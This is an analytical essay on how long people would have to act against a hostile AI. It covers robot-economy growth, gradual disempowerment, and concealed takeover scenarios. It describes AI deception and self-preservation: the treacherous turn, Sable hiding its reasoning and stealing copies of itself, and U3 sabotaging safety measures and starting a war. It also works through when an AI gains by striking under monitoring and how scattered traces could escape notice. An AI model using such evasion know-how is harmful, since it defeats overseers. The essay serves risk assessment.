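Growth speeds up as robots become cheaper to make. If the cost of a robot halves, the same factories can build twice as many each year, so the growth rate doubles. Across the whole economy, costs halve after about three doublings of production. In most of the industries that Forethought lists, halving costs takes between one and ten doublings, though for computer chips it takes only a fifth of a doubling. Forethought expects it to take between one and five doublings for robots.

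Suppose the world starts with 100,000 capable robots, the first doubling takes a year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings.

| Time since the start | Number of robots | Doubling time from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 12 months |
| 3 years | 800,000 | 6 months |
| 4½ years | 6.4 million | 3 months |
| 5¼ years | 51.2 million | 6½ weeks |

The number of robots grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years. The first eightfold increase takes three years and the last takes nine months. Halfway through the five and a quarter years, there are about 620,000 robots, just over 1% of the final number.

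Nobody knows how many robots an AI would need before it could do without people. If each robot does the work of six average workers, as Forethought assumes, 51.2 million could replace about 300 million people. Fewer might be enough, since the AI would not have to produce food, clothes or holidays for anyone. But if 6.4 million were enough, the window would close only nine months earlier than with 51.2 million.

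Most of the window therefore falls in the early years, when the build-up looks like a promising new industry. A law that took as long as the EU's AI Act, three years and three months, would have to be proposed within two years to take effect before the number of robots reached 51.2 million. There would then be 400,000 robots, less than 1% of the final number. If parliament waited another year, until there were 800,000, it would finish a year too late.

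The length of the window depends much more on the first few doublings than on how fast growth eventually becomes. If the first doubling took two years and everything else slowed in proportion, the window would last ten and a half years. If the doubling time instead stopped falling at six months, the window would last six years, only nine months longer than in the example.

Forethought bases its estimate of the eventual speed on how quickly populations of organisms can double. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build a complex economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days. Rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, can double in about six weeks, roughly the pace the robots in the example reach after five and a quarter years. Forethought treats these speeds as an upper limit, although evolution need not have produced the fastest replicator physics allows.

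Energy might keep growth much slower than that. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy needed to make their replacements. If this kept the doubling time at one year, the 512-fold increase would take nine years. Some plants that live on sunlight double within days, so the limit is not permanent, but engineers would have to overcome it before robots could multiply that fast.

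### The estimate from input-output tables

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) used more detailed data and also found a doubling time of about a year. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do any remote job at a competitive cost and can therefore operate machinery. He does not assume superintelligence or any other new technology.

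Binder's data are input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was within a couple of percentage points. Binder took the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and applied the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow when its output goes back into production. With 2017 production methods, a fully automated economy could double its output in roughly a year.

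The tables include the electricity, ore and transport that factories need, so the calculation doesn't depend only on the cost of robots. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Forethought puts the value of a robot's work close to that, but its payback is slower, mainly because its robot is more expensive. In the calculation, the economy still takes a year to double because power stations and mines have to double too. Robots and chips are such a small part of total output that making them ten times as expensive would barely slow growth.

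Construction delays make less difference than one might expect. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* models the delays in two ways, which give growth rates of 0.63 and 0.68 a year, or doubling times of about 13 and 12 months. Binder says only that the doubling time stays well under two years. Consumption matters more, since an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

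These rates describe an economy that is already automated. Today's economy has few robots and not many of the machine tools needed to make them, so the early growth of total output would be slow. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models a small automated sector that reinvests everything it produces and also receives a share of the existing economy's output. If the existing economy stays the same size, total output doubles after

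T = ln(1 + gk ÷ s) ÷ g years,

where g is the automated sector's growth rate, k is the value of its capital divided by its yearly output, and s is the share of existing output that goes into it each year. With a growth rate of 0.69, which means doubling every year, capital worth three years' output and a tenth of existing output invested, the first doubling takes about four and a half years. The next takes about a year and a half. Investing a fifth of existing output instead of a tenth would bring the first doubling forward by less than a year.

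Binder's own simulation follows a similar pattern. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Meanwhile, investors compete for machinery and builders, prices of physical goods rise, and factories may hire more people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots. To most people, the early part of the window might look like an economic boom with plenty of jobs.

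*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* reports that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will ever be able to do nearly all human work. For someone who accepts that it will, a better objection is that some essential material might run out. One reader of that essay calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. The reader granted that people would use less as the price rose, but gold is important in electronics. Binder's answer to the general worry is that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. That works when there are substitutes, but mining's small share of output doesn't rule out a shortage of an essential material that has no substitute.

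He has a similar answer for tasks that machines cannot do. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This is a good argument about growth, but self-sufficiency is a stricter test, because an economy could grow twentyfold and still halt if people stopped doing the remaining 5% of tasks.

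### What robots can do in 2026

Both estimates assume that AI can control robots cheaply and well, which it can so far do only for some tasks. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable model for turning images and instructions into movement. The company also tested its models on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany (凤凰网, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, but Google did not disclose how many attempts it made or how long they took. The trial was a proof of concept, far short of running a factory without people.

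General-purpose language models can also control robots by writing code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave each model five practice attempts at a task with a simulated humanoid, let it keep its notes and code, and then tested it in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It fitted a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor every time. No model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine, and all the models together put five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

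For an industrial explosion, how well robots work on a conveyor line matters more than how well they do laundry, because an economy built to make more machines needs construction, machining and assembly. But factories also use soft or awkward objects, and people will have to handle any that machines cannot.

Cost is a bigger problem for the growth estimates. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots. Each completed task takes about half an hour and $115 of computing. A person paid $30 an hour would cost $15 for the same half hour. Controlling a robot therefore costs much more than the estimates assume, while the hardware is already fairly cheap. Binder gives a price of about $13,500 for a child-sized humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree.

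Robot-control systems have improved much faster since September. Playground, which ranks these systems, measures the odds that the best one outscores a leading system from 2024. Those odds had doubled about every five months for two years, and now double about every five weeks. If the faster pace continued for a year, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks, at about three minutes and $12 per task. At the older pace, it would complete about a quarter. The five-week figure is a weak basis for a year-ahead forecast because much of the recent jump came from two models released within eight days of each other. Even at $12 a task, the robot would cost eight times as much as an equally fast worker paid $30 an hour.

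A breakthrough in control could reach every suitable robot as a software update, but it would not create more robots. When Forethought made its estimate in 2025, manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total, so the slow early doublings would still lie ahead.

### When governments want the factories

Robot factories need land, power lines and a great deal of material, so a build-up on this scale would be hard to hide. Millions of people would see the factories going up, whereas very few can see the first warning signs in *AI 2027*. But an obedient AI would build the same factories as a treacherous one. People could tell from the factories how close an AI was to self-sufficiency, but they would need other evidence to know whether it was a threat.

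Many governments would also want the factories. Forethought expects cheap physical labour to help end hunger and disease, and to make powerful new weapons possible. Binder points out that when output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighbouring state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to give them up, they would have to stop every other country from building them, and Binder concludes that "someone would say yes."

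The argument makes a permanent worldwide ban look unlikely, but governments could, for example, let the factories multiply while requiring people to operate the power stations and chip plants. If Binder is right that production can grow twentyfold while people do one task in twenty, a country could double its production more than four times and still be able to stop the machines. The rule would slow growth little at first. Pressure to drop it would increase once those workers began to hold back growth, or once a rival country had automated the same jobs.

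That power would also become harder to use. After the first stage, people would still do all the physical work, but production might be ten times today's level because AI was organising it. Switching the AI off could mean losing most of that output, including goods people had come to depend on. Leaders would have years to decide, but the potential loss would grow with each year they waited. With this much time, a legislature that worked twice as fast would help only if its members were willing to vote to give up the extra output.

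### Whether an AI has to replace people first

Kings and dictators have always depended on farmers, soldiers and clerks who vastly outnumbered them. They paid some of these people, threatened others and made it dangerous to organise. An AI might do the same. It could pay a power station's staff through an ordinary company, and they might never learn who they were working for. It could also threaten to use a weapon unless people kept its data centres running, a cruder version of the bargaining that Lifland thinks an escaped AI might try.

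If either approach worked, people could lose control before robots replaced them, and the slow growth of the robot economy would no longer guarantee a window of years. A single power-station operator who walked out would probably lose their job without having much effect. Many workers would have to refuse to work at the same time to stop the AI, and an AI that could read their messages might prevent them from coordinating.

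Ruling this way would still be risky for the AI, because it would need daily cooperation at thousands of sites from people who could strike, sabotage equipment or change their minds. As long as it depended on them, people would have a way to regain control, however dangerous. The AI would therefore have a strong reason to build robots, and people would have a reason to act before it finished.

People's bargaining power would shrink well before robots could do everything. An AI that still needed people for one task in twenty would have far fewer workers to keep loyal than one that needed them for every task, and it could afford to pay each of them much more. Binder makes a related argument about governments, which have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Governments funded by oil need them less and often ignore them.

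## Gradual disempowerment: a long window with no single warning

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could leave every government as free to ignore its citizens as one funded by oil revenue. In this account, people lose their influence because institutions no longer depend on them, which can happen without any AI attacking anyone or even wanting power. The process could take decades, which would seem to give even a slow parliament plenty of time to respond.

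### How people could lose influence without an attack

The argument starts from two reasons why large institutions serve people. One is that people make them do it, by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions cannot run without people. A company needs staff who might leave, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers who might refuse to cooperate. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

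AI weakens both kinds. When a company replaces its staff with AI because its rivals have done so, the workers can no longer threaten to leave. They also have less to spend, so other companies have less reason to make what they want. The government collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages. Elections continue, but a government that needs nothing from its voters risks less by ignoring them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in January 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them.

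Culture has had a similar safeguard. Groups with ruinous customs tended to die out or copy their neighbours. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. Once machines do the work, a society could adopt ideas that are bad for its people without becoming poorer or weaker. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch.

Normally the state, the economy and culture can correct one another, as when voters make a government regulate an industry. Kulveit and colleagues expect all three to fail together. Companies would spend AI profits on winning favourable rules, which would bring more profits, and people would come to see human involvement as a hazard. Duvenaud thinks that letting a human surgeon operate, once machines are better, will look like letting a child do it on Take Your Kid to Work Day.

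Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI had the goals its owner intended, because the pressure comes from competition between owners. A company's directors may want people to keep their jobs but still automate, because they would lose business if they alone held back.

### Why no event starts the clock

An imaginary tax office starts letting AI draft its rulings in 2027, with an inspector signing each one. By 2030 the inspectors read only one ruling in twenty, because they rarely find a mistake. In 2033 the office stops training new inspectors, and in 2038 the last person who could decide a hard case without AI retires. Each change saves money and probably improves the rulings. Until the last few years the office could go back fairly easily, which makes each further step look safe.

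None of these dates is clearly the first detectable warning. A competent observer visiting in 2030 would have seen an office that worked well. In *AI 2027* a whistleblower can leak a memo, but in this scenario there is nothing to leak because nobody is hiding anything.

The end of the window is just as hard to place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. The tax office could still borrow inspectors from another country in 2038. It would lose that option once the other countries had done the same, and it would neither choose nor notice when they did.

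Chin and colleagues describe loss of control at the scale of humanity as a build-up of local delegations like these, many of them rational. They point out that humanity has no central authority and no designed control loop. Nobody is responsible for adding up the world's delegations in the way that someone at a company is responsible for reading its security logs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that even within the armed forces, control may shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before authority is gone.

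People may not feel any harm for a long time either. Duvenaud expects goods and services to become much cheaper, and thinks people may live very comfortably long after they have lost influence. The frightening phase comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so often that land or energy is scarce again and people have to compete with machines for it, though they might have little left to compete with.

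### A model of fading capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, puts this decline into an equation. An institution's capacity, C, is its ability to contest and change what AI recommends. Each year,

C next year = C this year × (1 − δD − α).

D is the share of decisions that the institution makes without human deliberation. The parameter δ is the yearly loss of capacity from delegating, and α is a further loss in any year when people don't use their own judgement. The institution delegates more as capacity falls. It also delegates more when vivid crises need quick answers, which is the "policy myopia" of the title. Below a certain threshold, rebuilding human expertise would cost more than any institution would choose to spend, and Sahoo treats the loss as irreversible.

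| Case | Loss from delegating (δ) | Loss from disuse (α) | Time to irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3% a year | 2% a year | 40–50 years |
| Middle | 8% a year | 9% a year | 15–20 years |
| Fast | 15% a year | 15% a year | 8–12 years |

Standard measures, such as a register in which people can contest AI decisions, add 5 to 10 years in all three cases but don't change the outcome. Protecting budgets for long-term work from being diverted during crises adds more time, extending about 18 years to 38. Only a complete redesign, which also reserves some decisions for people and limits the flow of money between business and politics, lets capacity recover.

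These figures are derived from assumptions, not measurements, and nobody has observed an institution crossing the threshold. The equation includes losses but nothing that rebuilds capacity, so all three cases predictably end the same way. The choice of parameters is also weak. For the loss from disuse, Sahoo cites findings that mental skills fade by 10 to 20% a month, which would compound to more than 70% a year, but then uses 9%. One of the works cited for those findings is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. A check against American budgets puts preventive spending in 2007 at both $150 billion and 86% of all federal spending, although federal spending that year was about $2.7 trillion. For standard measures, the main text gives an extra 10 to 15 years, which differs from the result in the appendix.

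The model is still useful for showing that response time can grow while people wait. In the middle case, an office that delegated everything and never used its own judgement would lose 17% of its capacity a year. This example assumes that a reform would take the office three years at full capacity and proportionally longer as capacity falls, and that the decline stops once the reform begins.

| Reform begins | Capacity left | Time the reform takes | Reform ends |
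|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 100% | 3 years | Year 3 |
| Year 3 | 57% | 5 years | Year 8 |
| Year 6 | 33% | 9 years | Year 15 |
| Year 9 | 19% | 16 years | Year 25 |

With a window of 18 years, the office has to begin before year seven. If the reform took three years whenever it began, the office could wait until year 15. An office that worked twice as fast throughout could begin a little over two years later. Speed therefore still helps somewhat in a window this long, but the office gains far more by starting early.

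### Exposed before anything goes wrong

Delegation can also leave society open to a sudden loss of control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call this a "state of vulnerability". Society enters it once an AI system has, or could acquire, enough ability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control. They compare this state to a fully assembled bomb that has not been lit. Misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger the loss of control.

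An AI might disempower people by breaking through the limits on it, but people could also disempower themselves by giving AI wider permissions in government, defence and power supply because it is useful there and their rivals are doing the same. Nothing has gone wrong at that stage, so there is no incident to investigate. Stix and colleagues say they do not know when society will cross the threshold.

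They leave human disempowerment outside the scope of their report. It differs from their subject in an important way, because the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no trigger. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a slow erosion of human influence followed by a fast seizure of power. Someone who stages a coup today has to win over soldiers, who might refuse. If most of the army were robots, whoever held the administrator's password would not need to persuade anyone. Decades of slow decline could then end in a crisis that leaves people only days to respond.

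Stix and colleagues believe that most paths out of the state of vulnerability lead to loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. Given unlimited time that is probably right, but over any period people can plan for, the outcome depends heavily on the yearly risk. A 2% chance each year adds up to 45% over 30 years, while a 0.2% chance adds up to 6%. They recommend preventing loss of control indefinitely through testing, monitoring, limits on what AI can do and emergency plans that are easy to activate. That work has to continue for as long as society is exposed, including years when nothing happens and funders doubt that it is needed.

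### Votes, property and the power to regulate

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's estimate of the industrial explosion, doubts that people would lose control this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he points out that when wages disappear, income goes to the people who own the companies and machines. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than half and distribute the money. People with money would also decide which films and ideas succeed. Governments can regulate companies, and so few countries and companies lead in AI that a few dozen people could agree to stop. Honest AI advisers could tell them what was likely to happen. Davidson accepts that most people might lose power to a small elite. He guesses that a world in which everyone loses power, even though AI is aligned, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused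 by misaligned AI.

Jan Kulveit answered that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain still collects its taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king has almost no say in how much it takes or where the money goes. Property is secure only while a state enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but people without wages would depend much more heavily on that state.

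Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that gradual scenarios in general contain plenty of feedback that speeds up the decline and none that resists it, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects protest, political movements and open conflict, which could redirect or reverse the process. People might even revolt early, because of what they expect AI to do.

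These replies considerably weaken the claim that everybody loses power. Duvenaud admitted to 80,000 Hours that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would eventually lose even a small income from the machine economy. The replies are much less reassuring for ordinary citizens. If a few dozen leaders keep control of AI, they can still change course, but the window may close for everyone else.

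Jedlička is right that people would probably resist, but a revolt in the third decade would be much less likely to succeed than one in the first. Kings made concessions to people who could fight them or withhold taxes, and people lose that power as machines take over the work.

Davidson also suggests leaving much of the work until later, because people will understand a slow problem better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them. Whether waiting is wise depends on how far people can rely on AI's judgement. If AI advisers were honest, officials who had forgotten how to decide hard cases could ask them and lose little. If the advice were subtly wrong, or served the institution at the expense of its citizens, only people who had kept the skill would notice. Duvenaud sees good advice from AI as the biggest reason for hope, since it could help people coordinate as never before.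 He worries that governments will keep the most capable advisers for themselves, because few governments would let citizens use AI to organise against them.

A window of decades helps only if something makes people act while they still can. Sahoo suggests tracking how often officials challenge the AI's recommendations, but a falling number could mean that they have given up or that the AI has stopped making mistakes. An institution would learn more by switching the AI off for a week each year and seeing whether its staff could still do the work. If the tax office had tried this in 2033, when it still had people who could teach its inspectors, it might have found the inspectors struggling with the hard cases.

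## A concealed AI that strikes without warning

Switching the AI off for a week would expose the tax office's decline because nobody there is hiding it. An AI with something to hide could prepare for such a test. It could also choose when people got their first warning, and would have good reason to wait until they could no longer act on it. In the most extreme scenarios, the window lasts a few hours or doesn't exist.

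### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this danger the treacherous turn in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose an AI has a goal its developers would never allow. While it is weak, it expects them to switch it off or retrain it if it reveals that goal, so it behaves well until it expects to win by acting against them.

Bostrom argued against a plan to watch a new AI in a closed environment and release it only if it seemed friendly. An AI with bad goals that wanted to get out would behave as well there as one with good goals. A long safety record would not prove an AI safe either. If smarter systems had caused fewer accidents for decades, people would reasonably conclude that intelligence makes AI safer, but they might be wrong about the first system smart enough to defeat them.

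A test is informative only if a dangerous AI might fail it. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that their AI is dangerous. A safe AI would pass every test, while a dangerous one would give itself away in one test out of five. After ten clean tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

0.8¹⁰ ÷ (1 + 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 10%.

If a dangerous AI would never give itself away, the chance is still 50% after ten thousand clean tests.

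The AI also has to decide when to strike. Let p be its chance of success now, q its chance in a month's time, and r the risk that people discover or replace it during that month. Waiting is better for the AI when

q × (1 − r) > p.

Suppose a concealed AI has a 60% chance of taking over now and would have a 70% chance if it waited undiscovered. If the risk of discovery is 5%, waiting gives it a 66.5% chance overall, so it waits. If the risk is 20%, waiting gives it only 56%, so it strikes at once. Close monitoring can therefore bring an attack forward, but it also forces the AI to accept worse odds. A rival AI close to completion would have the same effect. In *AI 2027*, the AIs face almost no risk of discovery once they have captured the government, and Lifland told AXRP that they are "not in a rush".

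### The claim that everyone would die at once

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligent AI since the early 2000s, expects people to have almost no time to react. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that losing a conflict with a sufficiently capable AI would be at least as deadly as if everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". In his example, the AI gets onto the internet, orders what it needs from ordinary companies, and pays someone who doesn't know the customer is an AI to do the laboratory work. The resulting weapon spreads around the world unnoticed and acts on a timer. Yudkowsky offers this as a minimum because he expects a superintelligence to think of something better than he can.

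The AI would strike everyone at once because survivors could fight back or build a rival AI. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live far apart and in very different conditions. Anyone who predicts extinction, as Yudkowsky does, therefore has to explain why people could not stop the attack and why none could survive it and recover. This objection matters less for the length of the window, which could close with most of humanity still alive if the AI had disabled the people able to stop it.

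A more serious problem for a sudden strike, raised by the research group AI Impacts, is that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself too. Yudkowsky answers that a capable enough AI could quickly build machines that need no human industry, and so reach Forethought's nanotechnology stage without first spending years building factories. The case for a window of hours depends heavily on that assumption. If it is wrong, the AI has to wait for robots, as it does in *AI 2027*.

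### The story of Sable

In Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional AI takes over much more slowly and keeps people alive for a while. A company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, overnight on 200,000 processors to see whether it can solve hard mathematical problems. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable's thinking changes so much within an hour that Galvanic's monitoring can no longer recognise dangerous thoughts. Sable concludes that it could achieve more by escaping. Galvanic will train it further on whatever reasoning solves the problems, so Sable mixes its plans into that reasoning, and the training then builds them into every later copy.

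Sable could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved when the book came out. It chooses not to because a proof would attract attention. The escape and the attack then take place over months.

| Time | What happens | Traces it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| First night | Sable spends 16 hours on mathematics and on its own plans | Computing power spent on something other than mathematics |
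| Days later | Galvanic releases Sable to companies, and Sable steals a copy of itself | Eight terabytes of data leaving Galvanic |
| After the release | The stolen copy gets 2,000 processors and secretly replaces Galvanic's next model, Sable-mini | Missing money or computing power, altered logs |
| First two months of Sable-mini | Sable earns and steals money, recruits people and seeks access to laboratories | Freelancers who exist only on video, bribes, robots in a remote barn |
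| Five months after Sable-mini's release | Sable turns to sabotaging rival developers | Failed training runs, faulty chips |
| Some time later | An engineered disease spreads from an institute in San Francisco | The outbreak |
| Six months after the outbreak | A tenth of the world's population has died | |
| Three years after Sable left the laboratory | Sable learns to redesign itself and becomes superintelligent | |

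The window closes when the disease has spread too far to contain. It lasts more than five months if the first warning is the misused computing power, but if the first warning is the outbreak, it lasts only while the disease stays close to the institute. The study guide doesn't say how long that is, but for a highly contagious disease it would be hours, or a few days at most. A company that took 60 days to recognise a threat and 45 to act on it could stop Sable if it started from the first night's logs, but would finish more than three months too late if it started from the outbreak.

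In theory, people might still regain control after the disease has spread, because Sable needs human workers until robots replace them. But they would have to switch off the AI that is designing their treatments. In the story, every suitable processor in the world is working out cures for individual patients, with Sable-mini's help. People also see no reason to turn it off, because the police have arrested a researcher at the institute. The researcher says an AI suggested the work, but in the logs the AI repeatedly advises against it.

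Galvanic misses the earliest signs partly because there is too much to read. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, quotes the book's figures. Sable thinks in long lists of numbers and produces more than a trillion lists during the night. Even if each list were worth only one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all.

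The video changes this, because today's most capable models reason mostly in words. AI in Context wanted to show that a takeover might require only a more capable version of an existing AI. The change also makes the first warning easier to catch. Another AI could search a night's worth of written reasoning by morning, as long as the words accurately reflected what the model was doing.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and Sable might have become superintelligent straight away. The story would then have no months of theft and recruitment, and the window might last no longer than the sixteen-hour run.

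*Why did you pick this setup?* describes a case with no window between warning and irreversibility. AIs work throughout the economy until, "on some Tuesday that starts out like any other", they become able to push humanity aside if they try. Nothing happens that day, and if the first sign of their intentions comes on Wednesday, it comes after the point of no return.

### What preparation leaves behind

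Outside that case, the length of the window depends mostly on whether anyone can see the AI preparing. An attack may take hours, but the AI first has to acquire computing power, money, materials and helpers, which could take weeks or years. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that an AI would need just four types of skill to kill everyone. He puts the chance that superintelligent AI will do so at about 50%, though he does not claim the figure is precise.

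*Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, lists the four skills the AI would need: hacking into computers and moving between them, persuading people to act for it, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. Irving adds that AI companies deliberately train for abilities very close to these, and that the newest models increasingly conceal their thoughts. The list includes no laboratory skills or robots, presumably because an AI that can persuade people can get them to do the physical work.

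Using most of these skills leaves evidence. A hacker leaves entries in logs, a recruiter leaves people who remember the offer, and agents that coordinate have to exchange messages. Concealing its thoughts would help an AI deceive its developer, but would not remove a payment from a bank's records. But the evidence would be scattered among people with no reason to share it. In the Sable story, a bank might see fraud, a cloud company an unpaid bill, and a chip maker a bad batch.

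Suppose that a plan has twenty steps, and that each has a 5% chance of catching someone's attention. The chance that nobody notices anything is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

But if only one in ten of those who notice something realise what it means, the chance that nobody realises is

0.995²⁰ ≈ 90%.

The real odds could be better or worse for the AI. It might abandon a route as soon as somebody asked a question, but one good investigator might trace a single payment to everything else the AI was doing. In either case, people would gain more from comparing odd events across companies than from noticing a few more of them. Doubling the number of people who noticed something would lower the AI's chance of staying hidden from 90% to 82%. Raising the share of those people who understood what they had seen from a tenth to a half would instead lower it from 90% to 60%.

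Irving has also explained why the steps of a takeover might look harmless. An interviewer on 80,000 Hours asked him about an argument by Rohin Shah, a former colleague at DeepMind. Shah had reasoned that developers mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or a month, which is too short for a model to benefit from taking over the world, so models will not learn to try. Irving called this "completely wrong". A takeover would probably last longer than a week, but an AI could assemble it from shorter tasks of the kind it already does well, if it can correct its mistakes along the way. This would also make the takeover hard to spot, because someone who saw only one of the tasks would see ordinary work.

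The takeover in Clymer (2025), *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, falls between Sable's long campaign and Yudkowsky's sudden strike. An AI named U3 becomes superintelligent and secretly takes control of its developer's computers. It sabotages the safety measures and spreads copies of itself, some of them to rival countries. It then uses forged intelligence to start a war between major powers, and releases an engineered disease while they are fighting. Afterwards it expands from industrial bases that human recruits secretly helped it prepare, and outgrows what remains of the world's governments.

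Everyone in this story can see well before the end that something has gone very wrong, but the war looks like the work of human enemies. Governments that believed the forgeries would spend the window fighting each other, and might give their own AI systems more power to win. The hidden bases would be better evidence of the AI's involvement, because a factory needs land, electricity and deliveries whoever owns it. But a country at war builds many factories in secret, so the bases might not stand out.

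### Whether the AI could skip the experiments

Some critics think this preparation would take far too long and be far too visible. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and only a few vague paragraphs on the killing. Moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and Kaveh considers the logistics of a secret, coordinated global attack impossible.

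Kaveh also rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with chess. They argue that nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, but anybody can predict that it will beat them. A chess player sees the whole board and knows exactly what each move will do, while someone planning an attack in the physical world lacks both kinds of knowledge and has to learn by trying things. The comparison is also about who wins, whereas the window depends on how long the conflict lasts and whether the losing side knows it is in one. Greater intelligence doesn't remove physical limits on speed, such as the time a cargo ship needs to cross the Pacific.

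One reply is that an AI could simulate much of what people have to test. Irving told Tom Reed in an interview that scientists already rely heavily on rules of thumb, and that a superintelligence could combine much better ones with increasingly accurate simulations and huge numbers of automated experiments. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without computers the size of planets. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem in 2020, and few people have made that argument since.

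AlphaFold can replace slow laboratory work, but it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over roughly fifty years. An AI can predict the result of an experiment most easily when people have already done thousands like it. A new weapon would combine things that nobody had tried together, so simulation would probably reduce the need for experiments without eliminating it.

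The AI could hire people to run the remaining experiments. Sable bribes researchers, pays for work at disreputable foreign laboratories and lobbies for more automation in biology. An AI could save time by running a hundred experiments at once, but it would need a hundred sets of orders, payments and staff. It would therefore have to choose between hurrying, which makes it easier to catch, and hiding carefully, which gives people more time. Only an AI that could do nearly everything by simulation would avoid this trade-off.

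Untested plans also tend to fail, and an AI cannot rehearse conquering the world. Yudkowsky uses much the same argument against AI developers, who he says must make an AI safe on the "first critical try" because they would not survive to learn from a failure. The AI also faces a first critical try, since a failed attack might unite people against it.

An AI can practise hacking, fraud and persuasion separately, and a failed attempt looks like an ordinary crime. Copies of the AI may also survive to try again, whereas people would get no second chance after a successful attack. But the AI could not learn from this practice whether the skills would work together. In the Sable story, the disease gets out only because a security guard is distracted and a sick researcher blames stress. An AI that depended on such luck would need several attempts or a lot of patience.

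Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that recent escapes by AI agents are a first step towards a rogue AI overthrowing governments with military force, and argues that seizing that kind of power is much harder than people in AI safety suggest. This objection applies better to stories about robot armies than to the story of Sable, which never fights a battle. Steckler's practical advice applies to both, because many of the measures that would limit today's badly controlled AI would also reduce the more speculative risks. For instance, a cloud company that checks who is renting its processors might catch a superintelligence, but it would catch thieves far more often, and that alone could justify the cost.

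### Whether weaker AIs would be caught first

The best reason to expect a longer window is that AI improves in steps. An AI good enough to deceive everyone should come after others that try and fail. There may also be a stage when an AI understands that it would gain by taking control, but not that it should hide this. Yudkowsky himself has put the chance of such a stage above 50%. Catching an AI at that stage would warn people months or years before its successors could take control.

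It is much less clear how long that advantage would last. *AGI Ruin* treats deceiving one's developers as one problem among many that superintelligence would bring. If deception emerges about midway through these problems, developers could study the earlier ones openly, but the remaining half or so would first appear in systems already able to hide them.

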